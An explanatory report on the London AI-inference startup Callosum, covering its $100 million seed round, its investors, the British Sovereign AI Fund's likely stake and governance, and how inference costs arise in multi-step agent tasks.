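# Callosum's $100 million funding round and the British state's stake

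## What is Callosum, and why does running AI cost so much?

Callosum is a London company whose software splits AI work into steps and sends each step to a suitable model and chip. On 20 August 2026 it announced that it had raised $100 million in a seed round, an early sale of new shares to investors. The venture capital firm Atomico led the round, and the Sovereign AI Fund, the British government's £500 million venture fund for AI companies, also invested.

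Callosum's business concerns the cost of using AI models, which is separate from the cost of creating them. In the announcement, which appears on the investor AlbionVC's page *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer*, the company attributes its opportunity to money moving from training ever-larger models to their everyday use.

### The founders and the name

Callosum's chief executive, Danyal Akarca, and chief technology officer, Jascha Achterberg, are neuroscientists. They met around 2019 while working on their PhDs at Cambridge, according to Kahn's *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads* (2026). Achterberg told Lunden for *Callosum raises $100M to build an alternative to winner-takes-all in AI* (2026) that he had expected his PhD to lead to an academic career. They founded the company in Cambridge, and it is now headquartered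 in London, according to *Our first investment* (2026) by Sovereign AI, the state fund.

The source for their careers in between is Ian Hogarth, an enthusiastic investor and a partner at Plural, the venture firm that led Callosum's first, much smaller round. Hogarth writes in *Why we invested in Callosum* that Achterberg began working with the AI laboratory DeepMind during his PhD and then spent some time on chips at Intel. Akarca leads a team at i-X, Imperial College London's AI initiative. The British research agency ARIA also funded him to study neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells.

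A study that the two men led together, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2023, gives an idea of the science behind the company. Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes how the team built a small artificial network of computing nodes and gave each node a position in a virtual space. The further apart two nodes were, the harder it was for them to connect, because a real brain needs more resources to grow and maintain long connections. The network then learned a simplified maze task, in which it had to combine the start, the goal and the steps between to find the shortest route.

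Under that constraint, the network developed brain-like hubs, which are highly connected nodes that pass information across the whole network. More surprisingly, the researchers found that single nodes stopped coding for one property of the maze, such as the location of the goal, and instead responded to a mixture of properties at different moments. Akarca added that the total wiring cost was much lower than in a typical AI system.

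The founders' commercial argument is that the brain gets its intelligence by combining many specialised cells and circuits, rather than by copying one type of neuron billions of times, and that AI should do the same. The 2023 study only partly supports this. It dealt with the resources used by wiring inside one network, not with mixtures of models or chips, and its nodes became more flexible, whereas the company's argument stresses specialists. The study better supports the looser idea that a shortage of resources can push a system towards an efficient design.

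The company's name draws on the same analogy. Schley's *That Word You Heard* (2016) describes the corpus callosum, Latin for "tough body", as a mass of more than 200 million nerve fibres that helps connect the brain's left and right hemispheres. The Next Web's *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* (2026) ties the name to the founders' view that intelligence emerges from coordination between separate systems, not from one very large system growing larger.

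### What happens when a model runs

Developers train a model by passing enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Developers train each version of a model before releasing it, but every request requires inference, so the cost of inference rises with use.

AI models process and generate text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Providers bill by the token and usually charge more for output than for input. The models run on accelerators, chips built for AI work, most commonly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs).

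Inference has two phases, which use an accelerator very differently. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the input. All the input tokens are available at the start, so the chip can work on thousands of them at once, and its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the chip must finish one before starting the next, and it must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

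A chip that reads 3,500 gigabytes a second from its memory can go through the parameters of a 70-gigabyte model 50 times a second. Each pass produces one token for a single user, so that user gets at most about 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Operators reduce this problem by serving many users in one batch, so that each pass produces a token for every user.

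As the accelerator processes a token, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that every later token will need. It stores them in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to process the same text again for each new token. The cache takes up more memory as the text gets longer. An operator can keep the cache after the answer is complete, and if the next request opens with the same text, prefill can skip that part. If the operator has discarded the cache, or the next request goes to a machine that doesn't hold it, the accelerator has to process that text again.

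### Buying a kettle in thirty calls

Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare the price of a particular kettle at five shops and buy it from the cheapest. A question about history might need only one call to a model, meaning one input and one output, but this task needs many because the assistant has to get the prices from the shops' websites. Such assistants usually work in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search or a click, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the input for the next call. A job in which models take many steps, use tools and react to results is called an agentic workload.

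The calls add up quickly. Say that the assistant uses one to make a plan. At each shop it uses four, to search, open the product page, find the price and check the delivery charge, which makes 20 for the five shops. It needs one more to compare the offers and perhaps five to get through the basket, the address, the delivery slot, the payment and the confirmation. Allow another three for a cookie banner, a colour that has sold out and a form that rejects the postcode. That comes to 30 calls for a request of one sentence. (These numbers are invented for illustration, and a real assistant might need far fewer or far more.)

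The number of tokens grows faster than the number of calls, because in the simplest design each call includes everything that has happened so far. Let the first input be 2,000 tokens long, and let every step add 1,500 more, mostly text from web pages. The thirtieth call then has an input of 2,000 + 29 × 1,500 = 45,500 tokens. Over all 30 calls the inputs add up to

30 × 2,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 712,500 tokens.

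Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the total. If the system keeps the KV cache between calls, the accelerator processes each token only once, about 45,500 in all, or a sixteenth of the work. The cost of the same task can therefore vary widely depending on how the underlying system is set up.

Callosum targets this kind of work. Achterberg gave Kahn the examples of automating payments and computer use, and said such problems take many steps. *Callosum*, by DCVC, another of the company's investors, describes a general shift from chatbots that answer a single question to AI agents that work behind the scenes for long periods.

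### From training to inference

The consultancy Deloitte has forecast that inference will take roughly two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023, as Kahn reported in February. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a paper published in August by the investment firm Activant Capital, presents the same two fractions as current fact, but they more likely come from the same source than from a second measurement. The paper also gives firmer evidence from CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators: more than half of its fleet now serves inference rather than training.

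The accounts of the companies that build the models are less clear-cut. The research institute Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024. This shift toward inference fits Deloitte's trend.

Anthropic's figures do not fit it so well. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates that Anthropic's 2025 spending was $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes inference 40% of the two together. These estimates are based on press reports of the company's own projections. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, and most of it went on R&D. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026)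 estimates that less than a third went on serving customers.

So inference's share of spending at Anthropic seems to have fallen, though the two estimates use different methods and the comparison is loose. But a third of $8.9 billion is just under $3 billion, so Anthropic may have spent about as much on serving customers in six months as in the whole of 2025. Its total spending has kept rising, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. R&D includes experiments as well as training, and it also involves a good deal of running models, since some training methods have a model produce many attempts at a task and then reward the better ones.

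For Callosum, it matters who pays for training and who pays for inference. Training costs fall on a handful of companies, as The Next Web points out, while everyone who uses a model bears the cost of running it. A bank that buys access to an AI model pays for inference, not for training that model. The claim that "spending has moved to inference" therefore fairly describes the market as Deloitte sees it and most customers' bills, but it describes Anthropic's accounts poorly.

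Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling steeply but usage is rising faster, so total spending keeps going up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. For example, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that token volume rose 59% and spending rose 37% in the software company Vercel's data for July 2026. These figures imply that the average price of a token fell by about 14%.

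Supply has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power now does considerably more of this work. But in May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens still appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a phase of "sticker shock" among American companies over their AI bills. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that their concern about cost was the fairest criticism of AI so far.

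### One large model, or a mixture

Callosum wants to replace an arrangement in which every step of a job goes to one large model running on a bank of identical accelerators. In the kettle example, the model that weighs up the five offers also dismisses the cookie banner, at the same price per token. Another investor, Norrsken VC, calls this "one model, running on one type of chip" in *Building the intelligence system for the next era of AI* (2026). Hogarth traces the habit to three suppliers, Nvidia, Google and Huawei, whose bundles of chips and software dominate the market. The arrangement is practical because engineers can write and tune their software for one kind of chip, any free machine can take the next request, and nobody has to decide which model is good enough for which step. Callosum itself grants on its website that the approach "worked remarkably well" as a way of scaling AI.

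Callosum proposes a mixed system, which it calls "heterogeneous", that uses several different models, several kinds of chip, or both. Its software divides a job into steps and chooses which model and chip run each one, a process engineers call orchestration. A small, fast model might do the clicking and read the prices, and a larger one might be used only for harder decisions, such as whether the buyer would mind a three-week wait for the cheapest kettle. Achterberg told Kahn that a single model is "perfectly fine" for simple problems, so the argument for a mixed system applies to jobs whose steps differ from one another. The software can use Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's processors, the chips that Amazon designs for its own cloud, and newer designs from startups such as Cerebras and SambaNova. Callosum sells access to the system through Tailored Inference, a set of programming interfaces that it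 launched with the August round. The company says these let developers use new kinds of chip without rewriting their applications.

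## What was agreed in the August 2026 round?

In the August round, a group of investors led by Atomico agreed to put $100 million into Callosum for new shares. The announcement gives the total and some of the investors' names but not the share price, so outsiders can't tell how much of the company the investors now own.

### From $10.25 million to $100 million

After a period of avoiding publicity, Callosum announced on 26 February 2026 that it had raised $10.25 million in a round led by Plural. The Next Web's *Callosum raises $10.25 million to challenge entrenched AI compute models* (2026) also names three angel investors: Charlie Songhurst, who used to lead strategy at Microsoft; Stan Boland of the self-driving firm FiveAI; and the engineer John Lazar.

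On 16 April the government's Sovereign AI fund announced Callosum as its first investment, the same week the fund launched. According to UKTN's *First investment from the UK’s £500m Sovereign AI Fund announced* (2026), ministers wanted the fund to work more like a venture capital firm than a public funding body. In May, according to The Next Web, the press reported that Callosum was in talks about a much larger round of up to $100 million. On 20 August the company announced that it had raised the full $100 million, or £73.5 million at the rate in UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to ‘redefine how humanity computes’* (2026).

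The April and August announcements concern the same state investment. In the August announcement on AlbionVC's page, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes April as "when we announced Sovereign AI's plans to invest", and the company adds that the new round made that commitment official. The fund had therefore announced its plans before the reported talks in May, and four months before the round.

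### Who invested

The lead investor in a round usually negotiates the price and main terms with the company, and the other investors then join on those terms. As lead investor, Atomico hired Latham & Watkins to advise it on the round as a whole and Proskauer as its specialist counsel on AI (Proskauer, 2026).

The other investors named in the company's announcement are Plural, the American firm DCVC and the Sovereign AI Fund. Tech.eu's *Callosum raises $100M seed round* (2026) quotes a description of their part as "significant participation", which does not specify how much they invested. Norrsken VC lists the same investors and adds itself.

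AlbionVC isn't on any of these lists, but its investment director, Sebastian Hunte, wrote in a comment published with the announcement that there was "never a doubt we would back them". He doesn't name the round or the amount, though the timing points to August. Counting AlbionVC, six investors are known, and only Plural also appears in the coverage of the February round. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Atomico on Callosum’s US$100 Million Series Seed* (2026) also mentions unnamed "other investors and angels".

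Some coverage mistakenly adds a seventh name, the research agency ARIA. The Next Web's account of the February round lists it alongside Plural and the angels, and Tech.eu's funding database lists ARIA and Plural as that round's two investors. But Akarca told Kahn at the time that ARIA was not an investor. The agency was giving Callosum a grant, separate from the $10.25 million, for research on fitting new kinds of chip into its platform. DCVC also calls ARIA's money "non-equity" funding.

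ARIA's grant bought no shares, so of the two public bodies, only the Sovereign AI Fund gains if Callosum's value rises. Anyone relying on the database would conclude that the state had been a part-owner since February. None of these accounts gives the size of the grant, so the total provided by the two bodies can't be calculated.

### How a cheque becomes a percentage

In a seed round, a company sells new shares, so the money goes to the company rather than to the founders. A typical seed round pays for a first product and the search for customers. It usually follows a smaller pre-seed round and comes before larger rounds called Series A, Series B and so on. These names are conventions, and a company can largely choose which one to use.

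To set the price of the new shares, the two sides agree what the company is worth before the money arrives. This is the pre-money valuation. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, and each investor's percentage follows from it:

investor's share = amount invested ÷ post-money valuation.

Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI laboratory founded by David Silver, published both the amount it raised and its valuation. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion. The new investors bought 1.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 21.6%, of the company, which the two sides had valued at $4 billion before the investment. An investor who contributed $51 million would own 1%.

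Callosum's round size is public, but its valuation is not. The investors in the August round bought a quarter of the company between them if the post-money valuation was $400 million, or a tenth if it was $1 billion. Sail Research, a young American company in a similar business, offers a rough comparison. It builds an inference platform for long-running agents and raised $80 million at a valuation of $450 million, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Its investors therefore bought about 18% of the company if the valuation includes the new money, or 15% if it doesn't. However, Sail's $80 million combined a seed round and a Series A, and investors may have paid different prices in each, so its figures are weak evidence of what Atomico paid.

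New shares also reduce existing shareholders' percentages. A shareholder who owned 10% of a company before new investors bought new shares amounting to 20% of it would own 8% afterwards, unless that shareholder bought new shares too. Plural bought more shares in August, but it hasn't said whether it bought enough to keep its percentage.

Who gets paid first and who controls the company depend on the terms of the shares as well as the percentage each shareholder owns. Venture investors usually buy preference shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders and staff receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. Founders can also keep more votes than their shareholding would suggest. Neither the terms nor the price of Callosum's shares is public.

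### One of the largest in Europe?

Callosum calls its round "one of the largest seed rounds ever raised in Europe", and its investors and Atomico's lawyers describe it in much the same words. The description suits the company and its backers, so it needs checking against other rounds.

Callosum's $100 million, worth about €85 million, is about 18 times the average European technology seed round in the third quarter of 2025. Tech.eu (2025) counted more than 900 European technology deals that quarter. About 14% of them, or roughly 127, were seed rounds, which raised €587.8 million in total, an average of €4.6 million each. The electric vehicle firm Donut Lab, first on Tech.eu's list of the quarter's ten largest seed rounds, raised €25 million.

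Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), the Paris laboratory of the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, announced a seed round of more than $1 billion on 10 March 2026. Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* (2026) called it the largest in European history. Ineffable broke that record less than seven weeks later. The French AI company Mistral had already raised more than Callosum in its 2023 seed round, which brought in €105 million according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised it. The euro amounts for AMI and Ineffable below come from Tech.eu's *European AI startup funding raised during H1 2026* (2026).

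| Company | Date | Seed round | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence (UK) | April 2026 | €936 million | AI that learns from its own experience |
| AMI (France) | March 2026 | €885 million | AI models of the physical world |
| Mistral (France) | June 2023 | €105 million | Large language models |
| Callosum (UK) | August 2026 | about €85 million | Software that assigns work to models and chips |

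Callosum's round therefore ranks fourth at best. "One of the largest" is a fair description, but the two biggest rounds were each more than ten times its size. The gap remains under UKTN's narrower wording, one of the largest "by a UK-based company", because Ineffable is also British. UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* (2026) reports that Ineffable raised £814 million and that the Sovereign AI Unit backed that round too.

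A few giant deals also distort the totals. European seed rounds raised €1.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech.eu (2026), more than twice the figure for the third quarter of 2025. Without AMI, the total was about €515 million, slightly less than in the earlier quarter. So seed money was probably not much easier for the typical European founder to raise. A handful of AI companies were raising sums previously typical of much later stages.

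The three companies above Callosum in the table all set out to train their own models, which takes a lot of computing power from the start. Callosum mostly writes software that runs other companies' models on other companies' chips. When Plural invested, Hogarth cited this as one of the company's attractions, because such a business needs less capital than one that designs chips. Raising $100 million at this stage is therefore more surprising for Callosum than it would be for a company that trains its own models.

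The ranking also depends on what each company calls its round. In February, Kahn and The Next Web called the $10.25 million a funding round, and Tech.eu's database lists it under "Other". By August the company was calling it "pre-seed", so it could call the new round "seed". If Callosum had called the February round its seed round, the August round would normally have been called a Series A, and $100 million would have stood out less. Tech.eu also lists Recursive Superintelligence's €555 million round from May 2026 under "Other". If that counts as a seed round, Callosum drops to fifth.

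### What the money is for

According to the announcement, Callosum will use the money to scale its technology, deepen partnerships with chip companies and expand its team. DCVC is slightly more specific, saying that Callosum will spend it on hiring, research and computing resources.

The founders were more specific about their plans in February, when they had a tenth of the money. They told Kahn that they planned to expand the London team, begin moving into the United States and start building their own hardware infrastructure to complement the software. In the longer term they wanted to rethink the design of data centres. The August statements don't repeat the plans for America or for the company's own hardware, though buying computing resources could be a step towards building hardware. If Callosum builds it, Hogarth's point about needing less capital is weaker.

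No budget is public, but a rough calculation shows how a software company might get through $100 million. Suppose Callosum employs 100 people at an average cost of $300,000 a year each, including taxes and offices. That is $30 million a year. Suppose it also rents 1,000 accelerators around the clock at $3 an hour each, for its own research and to serve customers. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rent comes to

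1,000 × 8,760 × $3 = $26.3 million.

At that rate, the money would last about 21 months with no income, though the staff numbers and prices used here are invented. Computing could easily become the larger cost, because a company that sells access to models has to pay for chips even when customers aren't using them. Lunden sees the size of the round as a sign of how much more Callosum might need to raise later.

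### What the parties kept private

Callosum and its investors didn't publish the valuation, the full list of investors, or how much each one put in. Bloomberg's report on the day had no valuation either, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026). Bloomberg called the state's contribution "significant" but gave no sum. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises cheques of £1 million to £10 million, which would make the state a fairly small contributor to a £73.5 million round.

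The round probably had an agreed share price that was not disclosed, although HedgeCo.Net concludes that it "is not a priced round". Latham & Watkins describes the deal as a "Series Seed", a term that lawyers normally use for a sale of shares at an agreed price. HedgeCo.Net is more convincing when it warns that anyone who now calls Callosum a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion, is making up the valuation.

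The Next Web expected Callosum's filings at Companies House, the British company register, to settle the question of ownership within a quarter. AMI's filings suggest how much such documents can add to a press release. French Tech Journal's *AMI* used them to show that at least 67 investors had joined the company's seed round and received standard protections, and that the founders had kept control. The filings also showed that AMI had filled only about 94% of the round, probably for technical reasons. Callosum's $100 million is likewise an announced figure, and the company may have received a different amount.

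## How did the British state become a shareholder, and how much might it own?

The Sovereign AI Fund announced in April 2026 that it would invest in Callosum, and the company says the August round made that promise official. Neither side has disclosed the sum. The fund advertises investments of up to £10 million in early-stage companies. If it paid that much and the round sold a fifth of Callosum, the state owns about 2.7%.

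### What the fund offers

A month before the launch, an MP or peer asked the government about the merits of owning shares in AI companies. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that direct investment would help anchor "strategically significant" companies in the UK and give Britain a stake in the technologies shaping its future (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The fund opened on 16 April with £500 million of public money. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at the London venture capital firm Balderton. He led the fund at its launch with Joséphine Kant, its head of ventures, who had worked at the American startup programme Y Combinator. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* quotes Wise as saying that the team invests "on commercial terms" in companies it considers national priorities, and that each must have the potential to be a huge commercial success. So the fund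 meant to buy shares for profit, as a private investor would, rather than hand out subsidies.

The fund also offers things that private investors can't. The government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, promises startups up to 1 million free GPU hours each on public supercomputers. That is enough to run 114 GPUs day and night for a year. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU hour, it would be worth $3 million, or about £2.2 million. Companies the fund invests in also get visa decisions within one working day and an initial ten free visas for researchers. Officials help them find data, get their products independently checked and compete early for government contracts.

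At the launch, Callosum was announced as the fund's first equity investment, and six other startups received computing time. In return, several of the six gave the fund a right of first refusal, which lets it buy shares in a later funding round before others can. By June the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, and it doubled the amount available, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

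### Who approves an investment

At the launch, Wise boasted about the fund's speed in answer to critics who expected a state fund to be slow. He said his team had met one company's founders on a Monday, examined the business on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and taken the founders out to celebrate on Thursday.

His story leaves out who has the legal authority to spend the money. In May a parliamentary question asked exactly that, and also what part ministers, the department and the fund's chair would play in approving individual investments. Narayan answered on 22 May, in the exchange published as Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). Together with Wise's account, his reply gives this sequence:

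1. The fund's team finds a company, meets the founders and examines the business.
2. An independent Investment Committee decides whether to invest. It acts with authority delegated by the board of British Technology Investments (BTI), a company the government owns, and takes "the vast majority" of decisions.
3. In exceptional cases, the BTI board may decide instead.
4. BTI makes the investment.

Afterwards the BTI board reviews how the fund is performing, and a separate Strategy Board oversees the programme as a whole.

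Narayan described no role for ministers, the department or Wise in approving individual deals, although the question had named all three. This suggests that ministers set the fund's budget and aims but don't choose its companies. But he didn't rule out their involvement, or explain what makes a case exceptional or who sits on the committee. He described the arrangements in the future tense, five weeks after the fund had announced its investment in Callosum, so his answer is better evidence of how the fund makes decisions now than of how it decided on Callosum, its first investment.

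The committee's independence has limits too, because its authority comes from a board with civil servants on it. Endole's *British Technology Investments Limited*, a profile compiled from company filings in November 2025, lists a serving civil servant, Hannah Boardman, among the directors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then oversaw BTI, explains in its accounting officer system statement (2026) that a body of BTI's kind has its own accounting officer who is responsible to Parliament for its funds, while the department's most senior official usually keeps ultimate responsibility.

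The committee's membership matters because people who know the startup market well enough to run such a fund often have money in it. Williamson (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that Suzanne Ashman, who became the fund's managing partner in May, stands to profit from three companies the fund has backed, including the materials company CuspAI and the chip designer OLIX. His source is a financial disclosure that officials attached to an email by mistake. Ashman's former employers, the venture funds LocalGlobe and Latitude, invested in both companies, and she kept carried interest, the share of a venture fund's profits that goes to its managers. The fund had announced its investment in Callosum the month before her appointment. Narayan's answer doesn't cover when someone with such an interest must stand aside.

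### One commitment, announced twice

The government's wording in April also suggests that the two announcements describe a single investment. It wrote that the fund's first equity investment "will be in" Callosum, referring to a purchase still to come.

Company filings fit this account. CorpSignals' *Callosum Technologies Ltd*, a copy of public register data from about May 2026, lists two issues of new shares, on 23 January and 23 March, both before the fund launched. They more likely belong to the $10.25 million round that Callosum announced in February. British companies must report new shares within a month, so if the fund had received shares on the day it announced the deal, the issue would probably have appeared in that copy or very soon after.

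The government's running total shows how a double count could arise. When the fund backed OLIX at the end of July, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) called it the fifth company to receive equity investment. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists the first three as Callosum, Ineffable Intelligence and the drug design company Isomorphic Labs. CuspAI followed in July, when Sovereign AI (2026) announced that it had joined the company's $450 million round. Those four and OLIX make five, so officials were already counting Callosum about three weeks before its August round.

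They may have counted a promise as an investment. The fund may also have paid early, under a contract that entitled it to shares once the round had set a price, or it could have increased its commitment between April and August. None of these possibilities is evidence of two separate sums, so it is right to count only one until a filing or a statement shows a second payment.

### What the company registers can settle

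A search for Callosum's owners has to start with Callosum Technologies Ltd, which, according to CorpSignals' *Callosum Ltd*, has controlled another company, Callosum Ltd, since August 2025. Callosum Technologies issued the January and March shares, so the August investors presumably bought shares in it too.

In May two individuals each owned more than 25% of Callosum Technologies. They are probably the founders, since there were two founders and the company had two directors. British companies must identify anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares or votes, so no outside investor appears to have held that much before the August round. The state's stake is almost certainly far below a quarter, so this rule doesn't help to establish its size.

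Two other filings are more useful. One is the return a company files after issuing shares, which gives the number of new shares, the price paid for each and the total now in existence. Those figures are enough to work out the valuation. If Callosum issued the August shares when it announced the round, the return was due by about 20 September. It would be a better basis for calculating the state's stake than estimates from press releases, though it doesn't name the buyers.

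Shareholders' names appear in a yearly confirmation statement. Callosum Technologies dates from 13 August 2025, so its first statement would normally describe the company as it stood on 12 August 2026, eight days before the announcement. Unless the company files early, the first list to include the August investors may not be due until August 2027. The Next Web expected filings to settle the question of ownership within a quarter, but they will probably show only the price by then, not the names.

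The buyer's accounts will take even longer. BTI has existed since September 2019, and Companies House's *BRITISH TECHNOLOGY INVESTMENTS LIMITED* describes it as limited by guarantee, without share capital. Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to contribute a fixed sum if it fails. Before the Sovereign AI Fund existed, BTI bought stakes in technology firms through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), according to the government's page on *British Technology Investments Ltd*.

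BTI had net assets of £41.75 million and £5.5 million in cash, according to Endole's summary of its accounts for the year to March 2024. The new fund's £500 million is 12 times those net assets, so BTI can't pay for the fund's investments from the assets it had then, and the government has to supply the money. In July 2026, three months after the launch, DSIT was still using BTI as its example of a small organisation with "minimal funding". The phrase may refer to BTI's running costs, or officials may not have updated it.

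BTI's financial year ends on 31 March, and it has nine months to file its accounts. A purchase in August 2026 belongs in the accounts for the year to March 2027, which are due by the end of December 2027. Those accounts may give only a total for BTI's investments, without listing Callosum separately. The department's latest annual report (DSIT, 2026) does not cover the purchase, because its reporting period ended on 31 March 2026, two weeks before the fund opened.

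### How large are the fund's cheques?

Published figures for the size of the fund's investments agree on an upper figure of £10 million but differ on the lower one. The notes to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, which announced the investment in Ineffable, put typical equity investments at around £1 million to £10 million. Tech.eu reported £5 million to £10 million at the launch. On its website, Sovereign AI now offers early-stage companies up to £10 million in equity and, separately, awards and contracts of up to another £10 million. A company could therefore receive up to £20 million, only half of which would buy shares.

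The £10 million figure is a guide, not a legal limit. Officials added that "every company's circumstances will be different", and the fund invests in mature companies as well as new ones. Since April, it has moved to backing much larger companies. At the launch, Tech.eu wrote that the fund usually invested in seed and Series A rounds. OLIX was already worth more than $1 billion when the fund joined its nine-figure round in July. In November the fund backed another chip designer, Fractile, in a Series C round of more than £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Later that month it joined NSSIF in a $70 million round for the defence company Agon, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

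The government didn't disclose how much the fund itself invested in OLIX or Fractile. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) notes that the state's contribution to Agon is also undisclosed. But we can calculate how small a stake £10 million would buy in such companies. The third column below converts pounds at $1.35, the rate implied by Global Government Forum's figures.

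| Company | Valuation | Stake that £10 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Agon | $450 million | about 3% |
| OLIX | more than $1 billion | less than 1.4% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $5.1 billion | about 0.3% |
| Fractile | more than £5 billion | less than 0.2% |

If the fund paid an amount within its usual range, it owns less than 0.2% of Fractile. Ministers presented the deal as giving the UK "a greater stake" in AI hardware, which is a reason to suspect that the fund paid more for a larger holding.

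Shortly before the deal, the Telegraph went much further, reporting that the fund was putting "hundreds of millions of pounds" into Fractile, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. The newspaper's estimate of the whole round, about $700 million, was close to the $720 million that Fractile's founder later gave, as reported in EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026).

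But the claim about the state's share is hard to accept without confirmation. The smallest sum that fits "hundreds of millions" is £200 million, which is 31% of the fund even after the autumn Budget raised it from £500 million to £640 million. That sum would also be more than a third of Fractile's round, which included the state-owned British Business Bank and several large private investors. The phrase may have started as a description of the whole round. The investments in OLIX and Fractile show that the fund has moved on to later and larger rounds, but not whether it has broken its £10 million guideline.

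DSIT says it withholds the sums because they are commercially sensitive and most venture funds do the same. Yet the British Business Bank disclosed that it invested $20 million in Ineffable's round, while the Sovereign AI Fund kept the size of its investment in the same round private. A public investor can evidently disclose how much it invested and still take part in a sought-after round.

### From a cheque to a percentage

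Without the cheque or the valuation, the state's stake in Callosum can only be estimated. The calculation has two steps. The state's cheque divided by the whole round gives its share of the new money, and multiplying that by the fraction of the company sold in the round gives its share of Callosum:

state's stake = (state's cheque ÷ $100 million) × fraction of the company sold.

At $1.35 to the pound, £10 million is $13.5 million, or 13.5% of the round. If investors bought 20% of the company in the round, the state's stake is 13.5% × 20% = 2.7%. A £20 million investment, twice the advertised maximum, would be 27% of the round and buy 5.4% of the company. The table shows the state's stake under other assumptions, and the valuation each implies, including the new money.

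| State's cheque | If the round sold 10% ($1 billion valuation) | If it sold 20% ($500 million) | If it sold 25% ($400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| £5 million | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| £10 million | 1.4% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| £20 million | 2.7% | 5.4% | 6.8% |

The first row is the least likely, because £1 million would be less than 1.5% of the round and Bloomberg called the state's contribution "significant". For the last row to be right, the fund would have had to go well beyond its usual range for the first company it backed. The state therefore most likely invested £5 million to £10 million, for a stake of between 0.7% and 3.4%.

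These figures assume that the state paid the same price per share as Atomico and that its money is part of the $100 million. The first assumption could be wrong if the fund paid before August, because investors who pay before a round has set its price often get a discount for the extra risk. At a 20% discount, the same £10 million would buy a quarter more shares, and a stake of 2.7% would become about 3.4%. Nothing published suggests that the fund had such a deal, but it could have made one in the four months between its promise and the round.

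## How does the software divide a job among models and chips?

The state's stake in Callosum will be worth little unless the company's software can do a job more cheaply than a single large model can. SiliconANGLE's *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M* (2026) describes the software, Tailored Inference, as a cloud service. The service first turns the steps of a task into standalone software modules called blocks and sends each block to the model best equipped to run it. It then places each model on the chip that can run it most efficiently.

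Callosum's website offers two ways to use the service. Customers who "just need the best models on the fastest hardware" seem to get ordinary access to one model on a well-chosen chip. Others can have their workloads matched to suitable models, algorithms and chips, and only these customers need the software to divide a job. The announcement on AlbionVC's page says that "a selection" of the programming interfaces went live on 20 August, but doesn't specify which. It also says that the platform was already running complex jobs for financial services customers, so at least some customers were using the second option by then.

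According to Fortune (2026), the software works across the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers can use it without changing cloud suppliers or redesigning their setup.

### Splitting the job into blocks

In the middle of the kettle task, the assistant makes 20 calls to search, open the product page, find the price and check the delivery charge at each of five shops. To divide this work, an engineer or a program first has to notice that it consists of the same four operations repeated five times. "Find the price on this page" can then become a block that takes in a web page and returns a number. The rest of the job doesn't depend on how the block gets that number.

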